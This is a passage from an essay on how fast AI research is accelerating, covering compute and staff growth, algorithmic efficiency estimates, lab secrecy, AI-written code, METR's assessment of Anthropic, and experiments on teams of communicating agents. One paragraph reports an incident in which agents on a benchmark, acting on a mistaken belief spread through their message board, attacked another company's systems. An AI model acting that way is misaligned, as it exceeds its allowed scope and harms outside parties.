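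Neither source counts researchers. Epoch AI aims to count full-time permanent employees, so OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not count as AI staff. Much of the recent hiring has been in sales. Epoch AI found from job adverts that the share of open roles in sales and related work rose within a year from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. The number of researchers has therefore probably grown more slowly than total staff.

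Spending on computing has grown faster than staff. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Some of this computing serves customers, so the research budget may have grown at a different rate.

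The research literature has grown far more slowly over the long run. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years, while the stock of computing power doubled about every two. They explain the gap with a formula in which output is proportional to K^0.2 × L^0.8, where K is computing power and L is the number of people in relevant jobs. Each doubling of K raises output by only 15%, so the number of papers doubles after five doublings of K, or about ten years.

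The 0.2 comes from industry accounts, which show that research organisations pay out about 80% of the value they produce as wages. AI laboratories are very different, because they probably spend 59% to 75% of their research budgets on computing. The ten-year doubling also holds only for papers and patents over the long run. Scores on machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years, and patents have grown about as fast since 2012.

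### Estimating the gain in efficiency

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress in language models by how much less training compute a new model needs to reach the same ability as an old one. Companies almost never train the same model with both old and new methods, so researchers have to estimate the gain from whatever models exist.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, began by putting all models on one scale. Individual benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, so they combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula:

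score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On this scale the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year, which is roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

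Some of that improvement came from using more compute. To find out how much, Ho and his colleagues looked at three families of LLaMA models, in which the same recipe produced models of several sizes. On average, ten times the compute raised capability by about 0.39 units. After subtracting the part that compute explains, the best models still gained about 0.3 units a year. Getting that gain without better algorithms would have taken about six times as much compute each year, so they estimate that algorithms become six times as efficient each year.

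The answer depends heavily on the LLaMA families. The first two give fivefold and fourfold gains a year, and the third gives a twentyfold gain. The full range is from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

A simpler method is to pick a level of ability and plot how the compute needed to reach it falls over time. The estimate can be badly wrong when there are few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI points out in a review of the evidence that if that rate held for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 244 million times. Its best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

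Part of the measured gain may not come from algorithms. In distillation, a small model learns from a larger model's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but the 3% leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and his colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason. Epoch AI's review also argues that better training data, some of it written by other models, may account for most of the progress.

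Secrecy makes these estimates less accurate, because outsiders have to guess how much compute a company used. In a December 2026 post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. If outsiders have overestimated the compute used for recent models more than for older ones, they have attributed gains to compute that came from better methods, and the true rate is higher than they estimated.

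### From efficiency to r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses gains like these to estimate r, the returns to research. One approach measures effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but all three are very uncertain. The estimate for chess is 0.83.

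The number of papers is a poor measure of research effort. Language models use shortcuts between layers, an idea from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind them, while adding all vision papers would include a great deal of irrelevant work. A count also leaves out the thousands of people who train models at companies and publish nothing. It is also unclear whether papers should count as an input to research, since Douglas and Verstyuk treat them as an output.

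The other approach uses OpenAI's own spending and staff from 2022 to 2025. If everything is growing steadily, then

r = growth of efficiency / (⅔ × growth of compute + ⅓ × growth of staff)

where the weights come from the share of research spending that goes on computers. (All the growth rates are logarithms, so a tripling counts as 1.1.) OpenAI's compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, which makes the combined input grow about 3.2-fold. The result depends mostly on which estimate of efficiency one uses:

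| Yearly gain in efficiency | r |
|---|---|
| 3 times, the essay's assumption | 0.96 |
| 6 times, from Ho and colleagues | 1.6 |
| 10 times, Epoch AI's later guess | 2.0 |

An r of 2 would be well above the threshold at which progress can feed on itself, at least if the number of computers kept growing along with the number of researchers. (The essay cuts r by two-thirds for the case in which it doesn't, which is covered in the discussion of an intelligence explosion.) But the assumption of steady growth is a serious weakness. It gave nearly three times the fitted value for Stockfish, which was then a young project, and language models may be in a similar position. The estimate could also be too low, because OpenAI draws on academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI has. If so, the total effort behind its models grew more slowly than the formula assumes, and the true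 r would be higher.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

Another problem is that efficiency can rise without new research. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a factor of 21.7 over the old design, but a model with all the improvements was 7.9 times as efficient because their effects overlapped.

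Varying the size of the training runs revealed much of the missing gain. Before 2017, the LSTM was the standard design for language models, and the Transformer then replaced it. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a loose target for the loss, and one twenty-ninth to reach a stricter target, which takes more compute. The advantage grows with scale, and would reach a factor of 352 at 2023 levels of compute if the trend continued.

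The other change that depends on scale is in how to use extra compute. In 2020 Kaplan and his colleagues advised putting most of it into larger models. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that model size and training data should grow equally, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated the benefit at a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. The two scale-dependent changes explain 88% of the gain they could reconstruct, counting each doubling equally. That gain is a factor of about 3,360, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

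The largest of these experiments used around 10^18 operations, and the 2023 models they are meant to explain used more than 10,000 times as many. A slightly different slope for the LSTM would change the factor of 352 considerably. Almost nobody has tried to scale LSTMs well in recent years, and they might perform better with enough tuning.

If the result holds even roughly, it changes what the growth model measures. Suppose a company had stopped looking for new methods after adopting the Transformer and only bought more chips each year. Its algorithms would have seemed to improve by about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. The formula for r counts this kind of growth as the work of researchers, which makes r too high. According to Epoch AI's review, this makes a self-sustaining explosion in software less likely, although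 the higher estimates of efficiency growth point the other way.

The NanoGPT speedrun seems to contradict the finding that small models have gained little, since its contributors made training 31 times as fast without adding chips. Some of the difference arises because the speedrun measures time, while Gundlach and colleagues counted operations, which a faster attention library doesn't reduce. Their study also stops in 2023, before Muon. But the speedrun suggests that many small improvements can add up to more than their experiments found.

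Scale is also a poor explanation for the latest progress. According to Epoch AI's review, models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and Kaplan wrote in a December post that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. More likely causes are better data and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Neither is studied much in the experiments on older models.

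### What the laboratories keep to themselves

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, its design and the mix of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategic.

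In November 2026, Anthropic explained unusually plainly why it had withheld evidence about how much AI was speeding up its research. METR had spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data on this question and had written a report of about 100 pages. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the explanation by Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders. He said that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He evidently expects that a description alone would help rivals a great deal.

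Staff who leave a laboratory still take knowledge with them. *#2 AI Labs*, an analysis of staff turnover, found that among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% of Anthropic's had stayed for two years, compared with 78% of DeepMind's and 67% of OpenAI's. A third of OpenAI's recruits had therefore left within two years, many presumably for competitors. Engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic as the reverse, so more knowledge has probably flowed to Anthropic than from it.

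New companies also spread ideas. Reflection AI's founders, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, both came from DeepMind. But FutureSearch could identify only a few senior researchers from the three big laboratories among Reflection AI's roughly 320 employees. FutureSearch lists agreements that stop departing staff from joining competitors for 6 to 12 months as one reason new laboratories hire slowly. Rivals may already have found the methods that a researcher brings after waiting a full year.

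Some companies also release their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and modify the model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its R1 model in January 2025 with a paper on its training method. OpenAI had shown the first version of its comparable model, o1, about four months earlier without explaining the method. Epoch AI put the average lag of open models behind closed ones at about a year in 2024 and about three months in 2025, and the best open models are still some months behind.

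The gaps between the leading companies are just as short. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress. In cryptography, secret leads lasted from one and a half years to more than a decade.

The small gap between companies' models does not show that secrecy has stopped working. Companies that buy the same chips and start from the same published research would stay close together even if nothing leaked. A company can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model (distillation), which copies the ability without revealing the method. The comparisons also cover only released models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and was using them in its own research.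 The most advanced laboratory's lead is therefore longer than the public record suggests, and part of that lead is in the tools it uses for research.

Nobody knows how much work the laboratories duplicate. Failed experiments hardly ever leak, so secrecy should lower λ for the industry even if it benefits each company. The few known cases of simultaneous results, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, involve published mathematics. The laboratories' training methods probably overlap at least as much, since they are all trying to improve the same kind of model.

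### More papers than anyone can follow

The leading companies publish less, but the total number of papers keeps growing. *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (Johan Chu and James Evans, 2021) examined how such growth affects a field, using 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published more papers, a larger share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited, and the list of its most cited papers changed less from year to year. New papers also became less likely to ever reach the top of that list.

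Chu and Evans think that readers with too much to read fall back on work they already know, and that new ideas arriving all at once crowd one another out. In the growth model, this would mean a low λ for large fields, where extra papers would do little to speed up the adoption of new ideas. But citations measure attention, and an idea can be useful without displacing older papers that people cite out of habit. Old fields also tend to be large, so they may have slowed partly because they have fewer big discoveries left. Judging by the speedrun, new ideas may not be crowded out in a small community with a clear score, because people can tell whether a method works without reading the paper.

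AI has further increased the number of papers. arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers post their papers, limited each submitter to two a month from 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions in all subjects had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". According to Times Higher Education, submissions still rose to 42,152 in October. Paper counts were already a doubtful measure of research effort, and they are close to useless if they double because writing a paper takes less work.

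### Code written by AI

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude wrote 80% of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. In an October securities filing, the company reported that the figure for September was over 90% and that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code is only part of research, so the company also tried to measure the rest. In one experiment, Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In a September post, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

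A 45-fold rise in code doesn't mean 45 times as much research. METR (2026) calculated what an earlier claim of an eightfold rise would imply. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and if a standard economic model describes how coding and other work combine, each researcher becomes 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as productive. Every model METR tried gave more than 2. But all of them assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI wrote code, and AI systems may write longer programs or programs that nobody would have bothered with. A METR survey (2026) made this distinction by asking people separately how much faster they worked and how much more valuable their work was.

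With 45 times the code, the same formula gives a productivity gain of 6.7. If that gain acted like a 6.7-fold increase in the number of researchers, progress would be only about 2.1 times as fast with a λ of 0.4, as in Stockfish. This calculation is just an illustration, because faster researchers may duplicate less work than extra researchers do, and the formula leaves out the time that experiments take on the company's computers.

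Employees' estimates are much higher and not very reliable. When Anthropic reported that its Mythos model had made staff about four times as productive, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold acceleration very unlikely. By October, staff using the best internal model estimated a 12-fold gain in informal polls. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier survey of this kind for its small sample and how it framed the question.

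### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then spent eleven weeks inside the company and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a version of the capability index described earlier, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR also thought the August report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

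METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. That figure is a judgement, and Anthropic removed much of the material behind it. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

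The pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing the research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found that the best score on Epoch AI's capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. It attributes the speed-up mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One good idea can therefore have the same kind of effect on the index as a larger research force. The index can also show speed-ups that aren't real. When Ho and his colleagues tested their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. A lasting effect should be easier to tell from chance as more models come out.

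In October 2026 Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains in an interview published on 29 November, according to The News International.

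The two companies may simply differ. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, rated DeepMind's models substantially worse than its rivals' at coding and research tasks, and guessed that DeepMind therefore gained less from them. Even for the laboratories with the best models, it estimated that AI sped up engineering by a factor of 1.6 and overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.2. METR's figure for October is much higher, and the models had improved a lot in between.

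DeepMind's two statements are harder to reconcile. AI could contribute a lot to progress without speeding it up, if it only makes up for ideas getting harder to find. Or the gains may have come after the period the October report covered. The report deserves more weight for the months it covers because it gave measurements, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview, but no outside group has examined DeepMind's records as METR examined Anthropic's. If AI labour explains Anthropic's acceleration, DeepMind's index should climb faster as its models catch up at coding. If Anthropic's gain instead came from one or two methods that DeepMind lacked, Anthropic's pace should fall back once those methods are exhausted.

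## Teams of AI agents, with and without communication

Researchers can experiment on teams of AI agents in ways they can't with an AI laboratory's staff. They can put one, five or a hundred copies of a model to work on the same problem, let some groups communicate and keep others apart, and repeat the test as often as their budget allows. Most of these experiments date from 2026, and they come closer than any earlier evidence to measuring λ directly.

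The basic comparison is between best@k, the best result of k agents working separately, and team@k, the result of k agents who can see each other's work. Both groups have k agents, so a gap between them should come from communication. Comparing a team with a single agent would exaggerate the benefit of communication, because the best of k separate attempts also improves as k grows. That improvement is slow, as in the TopCoder contests.

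Researchers can calculate best@k from a pool of separate runs. If s of n agents succeed, the chance that a random group of k includes at least one success is

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n. If 6 of 64 agents solve a puzzle, for example, best@5 is about 40%.

### Teams with a shared log

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, ran the most direct comparison. Their teams had identical agents with the same instructions, no leader and no assigned roles. The agents shared a log they could add to but not edit. Before starting, each agent claimed a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. The file system let only one agent create each folder, so no two agents could take the same slot. Each agent then announced an approach different from those already claimed.

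As they worked, the agents posted findings, failures and measured scores, with instructions for reproducing them. Their prompt told them to adopt another agent's approach only after seeing a clearly better score, and even then to keep one difference from it.

Park and colleagues used three tasks. The first, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of 25 small games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules while clearing six to ten levels. In the second, agents write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. In the third, they write the smallest program they can that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy.

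| Task | Separate agents | Communicating team | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved, 3 agents | 1.4% | 4.6% | |
| Games solved, 5 agents | 2.2% | 8.0% | |
| Packing score, Sonnet 4.6, 3 hours | 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Packing score, Opus 4.6, up to 72 hours | 0.893 | 0.922 | 0.894 |
| Packing score, Sonnet 4.6, up to 72 hours | 0.891 | 0.910 | 0.894 |
| Size of digit classifier, 4 agents, 96 hours | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes (human) |

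On the games, a team of three communicating agents did as well as 13 agents working separately, and a team of five did as well as 33. The teams used about twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, but 33 separate agents would have needed nearly five times as many tokens as the team of five.

These ratios depend on very few successes. Four games account for the whole result with five agents. The published rates imply that separate agents solved one of the four in 6 of 64 attempts, two others once each, and the fourth never. At those rates, a group of 33 would almost always solve the first game, solve each of the next two about half the time, and never solve the fourth, which comes to 8.1% across all 25 games. If separate agents had solved each of those two games twice instead of once, about 21 of them would have matched the team, and if they had never solved either, no number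 of them would have. The existence of an advantage is more certain than its size, since teams of five solved the fourth game, which separate agents never did, in 65% of their 20 trials.

The packing result came from three agents building on each other's work. The first suggested placing each piece where it touches the most cells that are already full, but its program was slow and the score barely moved for half an hour. The second rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading the code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece, which took the score past 0.90. The third then also counted contact with the walls of the box. The 60 separate runs and the 20 teams of three used the same total number of agent-hours, so the comparison is fair on effort. But the table shows only the single best run on each side, and the best three-hour team beat both of the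 72-hour Sonnet teams, so luck matters.

In the digit task, one agent found a network that reuses the same small set of filters nine times, and the other three adopted it within ten minutes. Each agent then shrank a different part of the network. Late in the run, the first agent's version was 1,993 bytes, while the team's best was 1,970. The first agent combined its version with another agent's design to reach 1,959 bytes, and the other agent then removed two more bytes. The team beat the human record of 2,461 bytes after about 20 hours, while none of the agents working separately beat it in four days.

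### Where communication brought no gain

Teams that communicated did worse than separate agents at first. The team working on the digit classifier was behind for about the first hour, and on the games, separate agents did better while each had used less than about 400,000 output tokens. Park and colleagues also gave each team member a fifth of the usual moves, so that five agents together had as many as one agent normally gets. With this limit, the team did worse than one agent with all the moves on two games where communication had helped.

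Sharing progress also requires a way to recognise it, as Park and colleagues illustrate with a simple model. Suppose a problem needs ten improvements in a row, and one agent takes a day on average to find each. A lone agent needs ten days. The fastest of five agents working separately needs about six and a half, because it has to make all ten discoveries itself. If all five move on as soon as one of them finds the next improvement, they need only two days. But if nobody can check progress until the end, the problem effectively has only one step, and sharing doesn't help.

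They tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks whose official checks run only after the agent has finished. Two communicating agents solved 60.7% of the tasks, the better of two separate agents solved 62.4%, and a single agent solved 52.5%. The gap between the two pairs is less than two tasks, so this test shows neither a benefit nor real harm from communication.

The strength of a single agent may also explain this result. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 260 configurations with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The team structures included peer networks and hybrids of peer discussion and central control, according to Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. VentureBeat's *Research shows more agents isn't a reliable path to better enterprise AI* reports that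 adding agents usually brings diminishing or negative returns once a single agent scores above about 45%. Park's agents scored above this level on Terminal-Bench and far below it on the ARC games. A better model might therefore gain less from teammates on the same games, and Park and colleagues note that newer models now solve them easily.

When agents can't check their answers, a larger group can do worse. In Pavlova and Tanaka (2026), *Flag Game*, each agent sees a small piece of a hidden flag, and the group exchanges messages to work out the country. The researchers, at NTT Research and Harvard, tested groups of 4 to 128 copies of GPT-4o. Accuracy peaked at 16 agents, stayed flat at 32 and then fell. Small groups sometimes agreed on the wrong country, while large groups more often split between the right country and one with a similar flag. In one example, 16 agents correctly settled on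 France, while 64 divided between France and Peru.

In *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, NTT Research's own account, Shaw says that token use rose with every extra agent and that the peak at 16 agents is specific to this task, model and way of communicating. Agents naming a flag have to agree on an answer, whereas an agent that writes a faster algorithm can run it and measure its speed. The peak is therefore weak evidence of how many agents could usefully work on an algorithmic problem with a reliable score.

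It is more relevant to the parts of research that have no quick test. Pavlova and Tanaka cite an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems while working on a benchmark. A few agents had wrongly concluded that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify certain solutions. This belief spread through the agents' message board and helped motivate the attack. The agents had no way to inspect the scorer to check whether the belief was true.

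Agents in a group may fail to pass on useful information. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which four agents each held facts that the others lacked, and the facts they all had pointed to the wrong choice. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of the strongest model, Mythos 5, did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time.

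### Starting again from the best solution

Teams can also stall when every result has an exact score. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements at the same total cost: one agent in a single long session, four separate agents, and a team of four that could see each other's programs and scores. Three times during its run, the team deleted all its conversations and every program except the best one, then restarted with four fresh agents.

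| Task | One agent | Four separate agents | Team with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contest (score, thousands) | 795 | 964 | 1,103 |
| Code for a simulated processor (cycles, lower is better) | 1,426 | 1,220 | 1,097 |
| Route planning on a grid (score) | 64.0 | 70.2 | 80.8 |
| Small language model (error, lower is better) | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

*Averages of three runs. All agents used the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.*

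Four separate agents did 21% better than one agent in the programming contest but no better on the language model. Before its first restart, the team that communicated was 13% ahead of the separate agents on route planning but slightly behind them in the contest. Communication did not prevent the plateau. When Tan and colleagues let a stalled team continue for another 30 proposals per agent, it gained only 1.4%. A team that forgot its earlier conversation and then made the same number of proposals gained 9.2% at slightly more than half the cost, because each step costs more as the conversation grows.

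Forgetting seems to work because agents become more cautious as their history grows. In the contest, the size of a typical edit fell from about 150 lines to 30 before the first restart, and the agents' reasoning shrank to a quarter of its earlier length. On the processor task, single agents spent two-thirds of their budget on turns that produced no new program. One wrote "I've reached the practical limit of this machine configuration" at 1,710 cycles but later reached 1,644, and the best team reached 1,077.

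The best program already contains most of the useful discoveries, and much of the deleted history is failed attempts that make the agent expect more failure. After one restart, an agent tried a major change that made the program slower at first. It then added a small trick from a teammate's code, and the combination gave the biggest improvement of that round.

This seems to conflict with the usual argument for recording failures, which is that others can avoid repeating them. It also conflicts with Park's digit classifier, where the final design used a version that had fallen behind and that forgetting would have deleted. The two teams had different models and instructions. Park's agents were told to keep their approaches distinct, so perhaps they needed the restarts less. Nobody has tested forgetting on Park's teams.

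It is also unclear how much of the gain on Tan's four tasks came from communication. In the test that restarted stalled groups, four separate agents that forgot gained 7.0% and the team gained 9.2%, but the results of the three repeats overlapped widely. The separate agents still finished slightly ahead because they had started from a better program. The evidence for forgetting is stronger than the evidence that a forgetting team needs to communicate.

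In *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), sharing was more successful on the same kind of language-model task. Nine agents posted their ideas to a forum, where the others criticised each idea before anyone tested it. The team reached a set error level in 34 experiments, while a single agent needed 65. Starting from a good program, the team found seven more improvements, while the single agent found none in 100 experiments. Part of the benefit of sharing may therefore come from choosing better experiments, which matters most when each one takes a lot of computing.

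### Copies that have the same ideas

Copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents that could communicate throughout were free to build anything impressive, and over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light) or a compiler that can compile itself.

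*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) explains a group's performance by its number of "effective channels", or independent sources of information. Two agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one. In the paper's tests, two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. The models were small, and the agents answered questions by voting or debating, so the ratio may not hold for long research tasks. But a hundred copies with only five different ideas among them would still be limited by the number of ideas.

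Mixing models helps only if the agents don't immediately copy each other. In *The Interaction Tax*, Ann, Liu and Tan (2026) tested Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini on 11 automatically scored optimisation problems. Each model was best at some problems. When agents read each other's complete solutions, their proposals became much more alike within one round. This helped single-model teams refine their work but hurt mixed teams, which lost the variety that made them useful. The benefit of mixing models nearly vanished when Ann and colleagues left out one problem.

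They also found that criticism helped only when the fault was easy to find. In a problem about packing a bag under a weight limit, a critic could see that the bag was too heavy and remove something. Mixed teams that debated found a valid answer in all ten attempts, and same-model teams did so in two. In another problem, where a forbidden pattern of three numbers could be hidden anywhere in a long list, the mixed teams always failed and the same-model teams succeeded six times out of ten.

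Giving copies different roles is another way to keep them from trying the same things. In *AREAL-RSI*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) had four agents speed up programs for graphics chips while working separately, sharing findings, or sharing findings with specialised roles. With the stronger of two models, GPT-6 Astra, sharing findings without roles beat separate work on all four programs. With the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna, it helped on one program but made two others 13% and 31% slower than separate work did. The weaker model may have been worse at judging which findings applied to its own program.

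Sharing with roles gave the fastest program in all seven cases where the agents produced a working one. It cut running time by 2–28% compared with separate work and by 1–34% compared with sharing alone. If the three arrangements were equally good, the chance that one chosen in advance would come first all seven times would be about 1 in 2,000. But Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the runs or give each arrangement the same amount of computing, so the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

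Their system also restricts which findings spread. A leader agent can send an unsolved problem to only one other agent, so that one puzzling failure doesn't distract the whole team. It can share a finding more widely once new evidence supports it.

### Runs with dozens to thousands of agents

Most of these teams had fewer than ten members. In the largest controlled experiment, *Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave teams six hours to rebuild well-known programs from scratch without internet access. Each agent picked its own tasks, announced them in a shared record and merged its finished code into a common version. A team's score was the share of tests its program passed.

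| Agents | Average over five programs | Pandoc, a document converter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 33.9% |
| 8 | 20.7% | |
| 32 | 26.5% | |
| 128 | 28.8% | 50.9% |
| 1,024 | | 55.1% |

The gains continued up to 1,024 agents but shrank. On pandoc, each doubling from 1 to 128 agents added about 2.4 percentage points on average, and each doubling from 128 to 1,024 added about 1.4. Zhan and colleagues did not compare the teams with the same number of agents working separately, so their results show the effect of team size but not how much of it came from communication. Rebuilding a program is also easier to divide into parts than finding a better algorithm.

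In Anthropic's reports, how well teams of agents combined their work depended heavily on the model. Its researchers asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build an online fantasy game and tracked what share of the agents' code changes were merged into the common version. For two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the group grew, and 80 agents left most of their hundreds of changes unmerged. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 worked heavily on shared files and still merged its changes, though all the games, including its own, were bad.

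Searching for security flaws is much easier to divide. Anthropic had 45 communicating agents search 15 open-source projects, and they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the team's flaws were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods found about the same number of flaws per token. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so running both would have found more than either alone.

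Communication may matter more when the problem needs a new idea. According to Park and colleagues, Anthropic has reported an improved attack on the digital signature scheme HAWK, and the attack's key idea came out of an exchange between two agents.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was a far larger effort, involving about 10,000 agents. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the result came 88 hours after the first agents started, and the agents working on this problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. Nearly 100 agents had earlier solved a related problem about the Euler equations in about 50 hours.

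OpenAI split its agents into groups that worked on different versions of the problem, and encouraged them to try different approaches. It later used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and gave them to the others. This resembles Derex and Boyd's experiment, in which partly connected groups of students combined discoveries that fully connected groups missed. But OpenAI reported no run with fewer agents or with groups that never exchanged ideas. It also moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler result and switched to a better model partway through, so the run does not test the effect of communication.

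### Estimates of λ

Few of these experiments measured speed, but several allow a rough estimate of λ. In the growth model, progress depends on R^λ multiplied by time. If λ is 1, four agents working for a day achieve as much as one agent in four days. A comparison at equal total cost therefore tests whether λ is above or below 1, provided all the agents stay busy and work at the same pace.

Tan's separate agents pass this test. Four of them did better than one on three tasks and equally well on the language model. Even the equal result fits a λ of 1, because the four agents could finish in a quarter of the time. But the single agent was a weak baseline, since it had become overly cautious during its long session. A single agent that restarted regularly would have done better, which would lower the estimate of λ.

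*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest estimate of how communication changes λ. Zarov and colleagues trained a model to work as a company, in which a chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists who share files and a message board. With the same number of tokens, the company, a single agent and eight separate agents all reached about the same average score, but the company took a third as long as the single agent and just over half as long as the eight separate agents. The eight separate agents were therefore only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as one.

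| Experiment | Number of agents | Time to reach the same result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zarov and colleagues, separate agents | 1 to 8 | 1.5 to 1.7 times shorter | 0.2 to 0.25 |
| Zarov and colleagues, company | 1 to 9 | 3 times shorter | 0.5 |
| Zhan and colleagues, team rebuilding pandoc | 8 to 128 | 3 times shorter | 0.4 |

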